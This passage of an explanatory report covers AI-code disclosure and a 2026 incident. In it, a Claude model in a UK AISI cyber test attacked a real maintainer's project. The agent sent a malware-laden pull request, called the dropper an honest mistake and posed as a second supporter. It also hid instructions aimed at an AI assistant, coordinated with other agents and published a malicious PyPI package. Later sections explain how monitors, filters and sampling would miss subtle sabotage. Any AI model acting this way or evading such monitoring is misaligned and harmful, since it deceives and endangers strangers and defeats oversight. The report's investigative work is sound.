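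Jeff Layton went further and proposed dropping the tag, because contributors used it inconsistently and its purpose was unclear. David Hildenbrand explained that he couldn't rule out a model's involvement when a patch had no tag, and that a tag didn't show how the model had been used. Konstantin Ryabitsev later suggested adding a note on whether the model did the design, the code or the tests. Greg Kroah-Hartman defended the tag, saying that he reviewed patches differently when he knew about the model and that the tag was already helping him.

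By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in test versions of Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and some left the tag out on purpose. Torvalds argued in the same discussion that what matters is whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they use.

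That is a reasonable way to judge one patch. It doesn't help someone who needs to find every patch from a particular model.

Posch (2026) reported on 15 October in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the maintainers had decided to drop the requirement, and the Linux kernel documentation no longer contains it. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. They agreed that this information could go in the cover letter, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A cover letter is an email that introduces a set of patches, and it doesn't normally become part of the commits. Reviewers will see it, but anyone investigating a flaw years later will have to match each commit to an old email. LPAR objects that it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced a serious defect.

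Through all these changes, AI agents have remained barred from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A human has to add it and take full responsibility for the contribution. The kernel's history will therefore show who is responsible for a flaw, even when it doesn't show whether an AI agent wrote the code.

### Session records linked to commits

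A session record is a log of a request and what the agent did in response. The tool can save it and reference it in the commit. An investigator who found a suspicious line could then look up the request that led to it and see whether the agent had a good reason.

Session records are more useful than labels when the agent's code has since been edited. An investigator can often compare the agent's recorded edits with the final code to work out which lines survived and which ones a person rewrote. However, the link between a session record and the project's commits can easily break. Squashing or reordering commits gives them new identifiers, so a log that lists only the old ones may refer to commits that are no longer in the project.

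This method needs more cooperation than any other. The tool's maker has to record the session, the developer has to keep the link, and the developer's employer has to store the log and agree to share it. An audit of one assistant across a thousand companies would need a thousand such agreements, unless the company that runs the model searched its own logs.

A tampered tool could also write a false log, much as the assistants affected by Plugin4Shell reported installing approved plugins that they hadn't installed. Putting the log's hash in the commit guards against later changes to the log but doesn't help if the log was false from the start.

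### Watermarks in generated code

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text itself. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In one common design, a program uses a secret key and the preceding text to put half of all possible tokens on a favoured list before the model picks the next one. It then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but somebody with the key can count them. If a piece of code has T tokens and G of them are favoured, the test score is

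z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

Ordinary code should average zero, and should score above 3 only about once in 740 tries.

Code is hard to watermark because the rules of the language often leave only one sensible choice for the next token. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, of which 150 are more or less forced and 50 are free. About half of the forced tokens will be favoured by chance. If the model picks favoured tokens for 90% of the free ones, the code contains 75 + 45 = 120 favoured tokens, which gives a z-score of about 2.8. About one in 430 unwatermarked samples of the same length would score that high.

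A short edit is much harder to identify. With 40 tokens in the same proportions, z is only about 1.3, which ordinary code would reach about one time in ten. Deniable sabotage is likely to consist of short edits, but investigators can test many of them together. A hundred of these edits contain 4,000 tokens, of which about 2,400 would be favoured, giving a z of about 12.6. A watermark could therefore show that most of an account's recent work came from one model, while leaving the origin of each edit uncertain.

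The company that runs the model has to add the watermark and either share the key or test code on request. It could use a different key for each version of a model, which would restore the detail that the kernel's tag lost. The program that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so a model can't drop it simply by leaving a line out of the commit message. But people who run a downloaded model themselves can switch the watermark off.

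Rewriting the code, by hand or with a second model, also removes the watermark. Code that a developer pasted from another project may carry the watermark of a model the developer never used, because copying preserves it.

### Objections to inferring authorship

Session records raise the most obvious privacy problem, since they can contain business plans, customer data and passwords. The attacker who tampered with Cursor's copy of the Claude Code extension got in partly through login credentials found in recorded agent sessions. A company could publish only a hash of each record and show the record itself to investigators who have a good reason to see it, but it would still have to store the record.

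Even a short label can reveal too much. Theodore Ts'o objected to naming the model in kernel commits because some developers may be using unreleased products with confidential names. A watermark could also encode the user's account number, which would identify the developer as well as the model.

Detectors also raise a privacy concern, because the same measurements can identify people. Some of the layout measurements that Horikawa and colleagues used come from a 2015 paper by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues on de-anonymising programmers by their style. Some people contribute to open source under a pseudonym for good reasons, such as protection from a hostile government or employer. A tool built to find unsigned AI code across millions of repositories could be adapted to identify these contributors.

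The fairness objection concerns developers whose own work a detector wrongly attributes to AI. With a false alarm rate of 6.3%, a developer who wrote 200 commits by hand would have about 13 of them flagged on average. Because the detectors rely heavily on the commit message, people who write long, careful explanations would be flagged more often. So would people who wrote the code alone but asked a model to tidy up the message, perhaps because English isn't their first language. Human commit messages have also grown longer since 2021, which makes human commits harder to tell apart from AI ones.

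Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI wrote a pull request to an open-source media player. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines as they typed. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right.

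Asking people to declare their use of AI avoids guesswork, but it can penalise those who answer honestly. In a discussion among kernel developers in July, one argued that nobody can prove an undeclared patch came from a model, so only contributors who admit it face consequences, and they will stop admitting it. Another replied that hiding AI use also has consequences, because maintainers who feel deceived will trust that contributor less and examine their later patches more strictly.

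## Mythos 5 and the GitHub maintainer

The kernel's disclosure rules apply to people who use AI to write code. In July 2026 an open-source maintainer received a pull request containing malware from an AI agent posing as a person. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had created its account during a test of its hacking ability.

### The test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its July test, each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the filters that AI companies use to block hacking. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything to reach GitHub, and Axios' *Safety testers find more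 examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told them to stay off the internet.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* also reports that some agents on the harder of two ranges received the instructions for the easier one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the faulty instructions put a network off limits even though the intended solution needed it. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with faulty instructions. The institute doesn't think this error fully explains what happened next, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

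The institute counted an action as unsanctioned if an agent went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, while the other six models together did so in about 1% of theirs. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tries if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left on GitHub. The 19 actions also came mainly from one long effort by a single agent.

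### A bug fix with malware inside

In that run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system was getting software from GitHub and looked for projects that might be connected to that system. According to SC Media, it was misled by a developer's email address, whose domain also appeared in the test network's record of recent domain lookups. Many people share an email provider, so the match was weak evidence of a connection. The developer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

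The agent sent a pull request to one of the developer's projects, myNetwork. The pull request offered a bug fix but also contained a dropper, which is code that installs malware. The agent emailed the developer, urging them to approve it. It also filed an issue on another of the developer's projects and hid instructions in it for the developer's AI coding assistant, much like the attacks that Nakibly and Babo searched for.

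Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, examined the pull request and publicly warned the maintainer about the dropper. The agent edited the code, said the harmful part was left over from private testing, and kept asking for the merge. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to put malicious code back while appearing to fix it.

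Mythos 5 then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. According to UK AISI, the agent also considered taking on a new identity to continue.

Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies had made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. Mythos 5 continued its attack until it reached the test's text limit.

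The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. It says in its technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, that it had never before seen an AI deceive a real person this seriously without being prompted to. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

### A reviewer who didn't exist

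Anthropic describes an earlier case in which an AI agent put pressure on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, by publishing a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its pull request. Mythos 5 instead invented a supporter. Unknown accounts had helped Jia Tan in the same way over many months, but Mythos 5 did it within a single test run.

False supporters are persuasive because people treat a second opinion as new evidence. Suppose a real user is twice as likely to vouch for a sound change as for a harmful one. Their endorsement then doubles the odds that the change is sound. An account that the submitter controls will vouch for the change either way, so its endorsement should not change the odds. A maintainer who can't tell the two kinds of account apart will give the false one too much weight. Five such accounts would look much more convincing than one without adding any information.

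Requiring two approvals before a merge, as some projects do, therefore helps only if they come from separate people the project has reason to trust. Signatures wouldn't prove this, since each account could have its own key.

### Two separate discoveries

Demir and the maintainer kept the malware out by examining the proposed code. The institute found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began checking within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

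General network monitoring raised the alert because of the route the data took, which was only a side effect of the attack. Nobody was watching the agents' actions in real time. Without the alert, the institute might have learned of the pull request much later, perhaps from a complaint.

Each side also lacked information the other had. Demir could read the code but couldn't see who was behind the accounts. The institute had a complete record of what the agent had done, but the maintainer had to decide without it. GitHub had a third perspective. It suspended an account after an agent used it to create malicious repositories, according to SC Media. The agent appealed the suspension.

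Once the institute knew what to look for, its staff reviewed all 122 runs with automatic scans and expert reading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that they also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. This resembles the search for GlassWorm's decoder, except that the institute searched logs of what agents did. Such a search can find attacks that share no code, but only the organisation that holds the logs can run it.

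### Messages that later agents found

The runs were supposed to be separate, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them.

This is direct evidence of coordination, and stronger evidence than a repeated flaw. Copies of a model can make the same mistake because they learned the same thing, but a later agent is very unlikely to have ended up with an earlier agent's account by coincidence. The agents didn't need a private channel because a public website served as their shared memory.

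OpenAI agents have coordinated too. During a cybersecurity test, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, 2026), found that the agents had shared an unsanctioned message board.

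Neither group of agents was planting subtle flaws in other people's software. But agents that can pass on accounts and instructions could also divide a set of edits among themselves, and investigators would have to look for the messages they used to do it. Public messages between agents are easy to copy and search, though many are harmless because projects also use such messages to coordinate their own agents.

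### How close this comes to a coordinated change

Mythos 5 aimed its main attack at one developer's projects, so the case is narrower than a coordinated change across many codebases. Its objective was hidden from the maintainer, but the people running the test knew it because they had assigned it. The institute concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task, and there is no sign of a longer-term aim.

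The agent's denial wasn't plausible either, because nobody adds a malware installer to a bug fix by accident. Running the code in isolation was enough to expose the installer. If the pull request had instead left out a check on who may open a file, Demir's test might have shown a program working normally, and the excuse of an honest mistake would have been believable. The maintainer might then have accepted the agent's correction and merged the rest.

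According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic examined eight other runs, and in five of them Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions that would influence the verdict. A project that relies on an AI reviewer would need to ensure that text in a pull request can't change the reviewer's instructions. In six of the runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer it was running on.

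An attack in one run matters more if other copies of the model would do the same. The institute restarted the run to test whether they would.

### Sixteen clarifications

Investigators can come close to rerunning an AI model's past situation with one fact changed, which wasn't possible for Jia Tan's situation in February 2024, during the xz attack. The institute published its experiments on 23 October, the same day Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

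A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model write such a summary just before it submitted the malicious change. They corrected wording that described real people as "personas", then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

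Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of the model's commands, so the experiments couldn't harm anyone. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%, so the instruction clearly helped, but the remaining risk is uncertain.

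"Continuing the attack" includes preparing a harmful action as well as carrying it out. By this broad measure, ten models continued in 42% of 2,250 runs. In the main comparison of seven models, six often attacked when they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

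An auditor therefore has to give a coding assistant realistic work and examine what it produces, because questioning it is a poor substitute. Marks and colleagues had trained their model to hide its objective when questioned, but Mythos 5 could give the right answer and still do the wrong thing without any such training.

### Poor reasons for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the person was part of the test. Across all the models, the researchers identified 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file (instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant). Many human developers have such a file, so it is very weak evidence that the maintainer is invented.

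Other arguments were circular. In some answers, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible test would never require an attack on a stranger, so this person must be part of the test. That assumes the test required the attack, which was the original mistake.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could therefore go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning. Lack of ability doesn't explain it well, since Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. The researchers had Opus 5 judge what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of these runs. The observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported such a link in only one.

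Some suspicion was reasonable, because a cyber range is a simulation and could well include invented people. Continuing to attack is harder to excuse once the summary the model is working from identifies them as real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic had found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning in September, when it analysed other incidents. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours convenient conclusions, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to test this.

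The finding also weakens reasoning logs as evidence of an AI's intentions. These logs are one of the best sources of such evidence because they can reveal a plan that the finished code hides, but a monitor may miss a problem if it accepts an agent's claim that its target is simulated. In a separate Anthropic incident, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 for this reason. A monitor should therefore compare the agent's reasons with what the agent had actually seen. If a coding agent removes a security check "because this is only a demo", for example, somebody should check whether it is a demo.

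### A hundred other challenges

Restarting one run can't show whether the behaviour depends on that run's circumstances. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each starting at a point where several attempts had already failed. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
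|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5's reasoning for not completing an attack was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's text limit before they were due to end.

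GPT-6 Astra's behavior is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models, so newer models have not improved at every company.

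These percentages don't apply to ordinary programming, because the models had a hacking task, a history of failure and no cyber filters. An assistant asked to speed up a login page has much less reason to attack a stranger, and nobody has measured how often it would.

### Why newer Claude models behaved better

The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked far less. They worked closely together and shared findings, so their agreement isn't fully independent. Anthropic paid more attention to the original transcripts, while the institute's main evidence comes from its simulations. XenoSpectrum, which compared the two accounts, adds that models were less likely to attack if they recognised harm early, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

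Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Anthropic thought the model had strayed slightly less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first.

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, may have contributed to the improvement. The institute says the newer models may instead have been better at noticing that they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible test in only 2% of the simulated challenges, much less often than the newer Claude models' reasoning did.

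A rough calculation shows how much awareness the second explanation needs. Suppose a newer model is just as willing to attack as Mythos 5, but never does so when it suspects a test of its conduct. If it is suspicious in a share s of runs, its attack rate will be

60% × (1 − s).

To bring the rate down to the 1% measured for Opus 5, s would have to be about 98%. For Mythos 5.1, it would have to be 99.5%. Awareness would have to be almost total to explain the whole improvement, so something else probably changed too. But a model can suspect a test without writing this down, so the rate of suspicion in its visible reasoning may be lower than the true rate.

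Researchers could compare attack rates only in runs where the model shows no suspicion. This would help, though scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also offer less temptation to attack. More convincing simulations would be better, and Järviniemi and colleagues are working on them. METR is also receiving the original transcripts for an independent review.

Using the live internet again would remove the doubt about realism, but it would put strangers at risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened internet access and now monitors its tests as they run. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

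Tests of coding assistants face the same difficulty. CrowdStrike's comparison of prompts relied on DeepSeek-R1 writing the same code for a tester as for a real customer. A model that recognises an audit could write sound code during it and introduce flaws only in real projects. Auditors can reduce this risk by using real developers' requests, with their permission, and by checking code that the assistant wrote before anyone planned an audit.

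## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

After the Mythos 5 pull request, the UK institute searched its own logs for similar behaviour. The provider of a widely used model has many more logs to search. For each task, it may hold the developer's request, the files the model opened, the reasoning the model wrote and every edit it made, including edits the developer discarded. If a maintainer found a missing permission check, the provider could look up what the developer had asked for, whether the model's reasoning mentioned the check, and how often the model left out the same check for other customers.

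Providers already examine their records for misuse. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which it saw people abusing Claude. In a search for coordinated sabotage, the suspect would be the model rather than the user, so the provider would have to examine conversations in which the user had done nothing wrong. A company that lets people download its model, as DeepSeek does, gets no records from those who run it on their own machines.

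### A malicious package on PyPI

Anthropic's search began with tests that went wrong. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the exercises.

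In one exercise, Mythos 5 found that the setup instructions for a fictional company's developers included a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It published a malicious package under that name, expecting its target to install it. Charlie Eriksen had closed the same kind of opening in January by registering react-codeshift.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database.

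Anthropic didn't name the package in its July report, but outsiders could look for it because PyPI is public. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that someone called Boyd correctly identified it as mlflow-ui, apparently in early August. Boyd could not have learned from PyPI why the model had published it, because that was in the transcript, which Anthropic released later.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

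On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own cyber tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents within a day. In two of them, different models had broken into real companies' systems while looking for their targets.

Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this approach missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command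 for doing so didn't work, and the model then broke into a stranger's machine.

The results of the first search did not reveal this gap, because a search can flag only the transcripts it includes. Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. The Linux developers similarly needed the University of Minnesota's help to find the last email address.

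Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many tests unrelated to hacking. They also included training runs and logs from subagents, which are agents that another agent assigns part of a task.

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Wider collection | About 481 million |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9.2 million |
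| Belonging to the four known incidents | 7 |

The first filter removed about 98% of the transcripts. Claude reviewed the remaining 9.2 million, found the four known incidents again, and found no others of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent tests, Anthropic found that models had used various configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside system.

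People couldn't have done the second stage. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than 750 working years. Ten minutes is also optimistic, because the runs in the four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work.

Finding the four incidents again is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. A search with a 50% chance of catching each serious incident would miss about half of them, yet it would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, and they were long and conspicuous.

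The company published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for either stage. It could measure both by planting test incidents in the collection, much as PRWeaver planted attacks in pull requests. The incidents should come from people who haven't seen the filter, or they will probably resemble what the filter already catches.

Using Claude to review Claude's work raises the problem of shared blind spots. A model's stated reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer.

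### Why this filter would miss a subtle edit

The first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This suited Anthropic's question because a model can't break into an outside system without contacting it, and the contact will usually leave an address in the transcript. A simple program can find addresses without interpreting the rest of the text.

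An assistant can sabotage code without contacting any outside system. Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can download their invoices, and the assistant leaves out the check on who owns each invoice. The transcript might contain the request, two edited files and a passing test. The filter would drop this transcript before Claude saw it, because it contains no address. If the assistant had looked something up online, the transcript would pass the filter, but Claude would be looking for a break-in and would see a routine programming task.

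The search therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the transcripts contain sabotaged code. Finding sabotaged code would require a different filter, and no feature of the text marks a harmful edit as clearly as an address marks internet access. A filter could select edits that affect logins, permissions or encryption, but most of those are legitimate, so the base-rate problem would recur. If the filter kept 5% of the 481 million transcripts, about 24 million would go to the second stage. Even if that stage wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, people would have to read 24,000 false alarms.

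A provider can make better use of its records by comparing groups of edits. Suppose an assistant leaves out a certain check in 2% of relevant edits for most customers, but in 2.4% for customers in one country. Investigators would need about 21,000 edits from each group to detect that difference, by the same calculation as for DeepSeek-R1. Few companies could supply that many, but the provider of a popular assistant probably could.

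A difference might have an innocent cause, such as older software in that country. The provider could check by rerunning the original requests with the country changed. It may still have the exact model version that wrote the code, even if customers can no longer use it.

If a suspicious pattern survived that test, the provider could look for its origin in training. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5's habit of excusing bad behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and the habit appeared in about 0.025% of these training episodes. Most of the episodes where it appeared were computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. But the habit became less common as training went on, so Anthropic couldn't conclude that training had rewarded it.

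Anthropic also took a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it with more exercises in accepting limits. This version was less prone to biased reasoning than the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left an early set of such exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. Outsiders would have needed the saved copy and the training materials to run this experiment.

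### Searching customers' code

The transcript categories Anthropic lists are internal, and it says the cyber tests ran on equipment with no access to customer data. A search for sabotage in real projects would have to include customers' code, which raises the same privacy problem as session records. Automatic scanning would limit how much people see, but someone would still have to read the flagged sessions.

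The provider also has to keep the records long enough. The January incident came to light in August. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, the January transcript would have been gone by early March at the latest, months before anyone looked for it. A deniable flaw in a customer's project could easily go unnoticed for longer. But a large store of old sessions is valuable to thieves, as the Cursor break-in showed.

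One compromise would be to delete the code and keep a short description of each edit, including the model version, the kind of task and whether certain checks were present. This would be enough for the comparison between countries, but not for finding a flaw that nobody had thought to record, because the code would be gone.

Customers could also search their own records and share only the totals. If 200 companies each counted how often the assistant left out a certain check, they could combine the counts without showing anyone their code. They would need to agree on what to count, and a company with many flaws might be reluctant to report them.

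### Monitoring agents as they work

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the incidents and has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic had monitored test runs less closely, checking some high-risk tests in real time but generally running automatic reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

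In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case strengthens this criticism because it went undetected for about seven months.

Anthropic described its internal monitoring in an August risk report, which ai.rud.is (2026) summarises. Some monitors read only the model's output, while others also read the request.

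| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with significant effects, from common coding agents | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

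Random sampling is more likely to find a campaign of harmful edits than a single one. If a model makes ten harmful edits and a monitor checks a random 25% of such actions, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one. If it checks only 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and the model would have to make about 1,150 harmful edits for the chance to reach 90%. The monitor also has to recognise the edit as harmful, which is the harder part when the flaw could pass for an accident.

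A second automatic stage removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. That number is manageable, but researchers can still misjudge cases. When Anthropic checked its training tasks for flaws that models could exploit, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use for longer. Reviewers could also wrongly dismiss a warning about a missing permission check.

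Since the incidents, Anthropic has also built a live monitor for its tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has introduced tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. Other companies have said much less publicly about how they monitor coding agents.

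Customers also have some live protection. In Claude Code's auto mode, a program called a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run and allows or blocks them. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed. Anthropic tested the classifier on transcripts from the first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of those by an internal research model, whose attack looked much like a normal hacking exercise.

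These live tools are designed to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as attacking a server or deleting data. Coding agents are meant to edit files, so a classifier would be unlikely to block an edit that leaves out a check. Catching the omission would require a reviewer that can compare the edit with what the code should do. Anthropic runs automatic reviewers on changes to its own infrastructure code before they merge, but a customer's project has such a reviewer only if somebody sets one up.

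### Outside access to the records

A provider that investigates its own model has a stake in the result. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind and admitted it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. The correction is to the company's credit, but nobody outside the company had the records needed to challenge the first report when it came out.

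Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR gets transcripts from before and after the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The wider range of transcripts matters because the company's first search went wrong in choosing which ones to include. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. As of early December, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on the incidents.

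METR has published other work based on access to Anthropic. One of its researchers spent weeks inside the company testing how it monitors its agents and found weaknesses, though METR (2026) thought current models would find them very hard to exploit. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

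The terms changed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

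Anthropic used that power in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about the incidents. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know how much of the report they have to take on trust.

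An investigation of sabotaged code could face the same difficulty. Evaluators might report that an assistant wrote weaker code for certain customers but be unable to show the code because it belonged to those customers. They could still publish the counts, the method and the size of each group so that other researchers could check the statistics.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement is inadequate because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given. An accountant with such ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit. These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, but six people with access to the transcripts can notice things that nobody outside could. The public can judge the work better if METR explains what it asked for and what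 it received.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra co-wrote METR's August report on the OpenAI agents but was writing here in a personal capacity. Cotra would rather the evidence were public than have everyone depend on experts' private judgement. Publishing Mythos 5's PyPI transcript was a step towards this, because anyone can now check Anthropic's reading of it.

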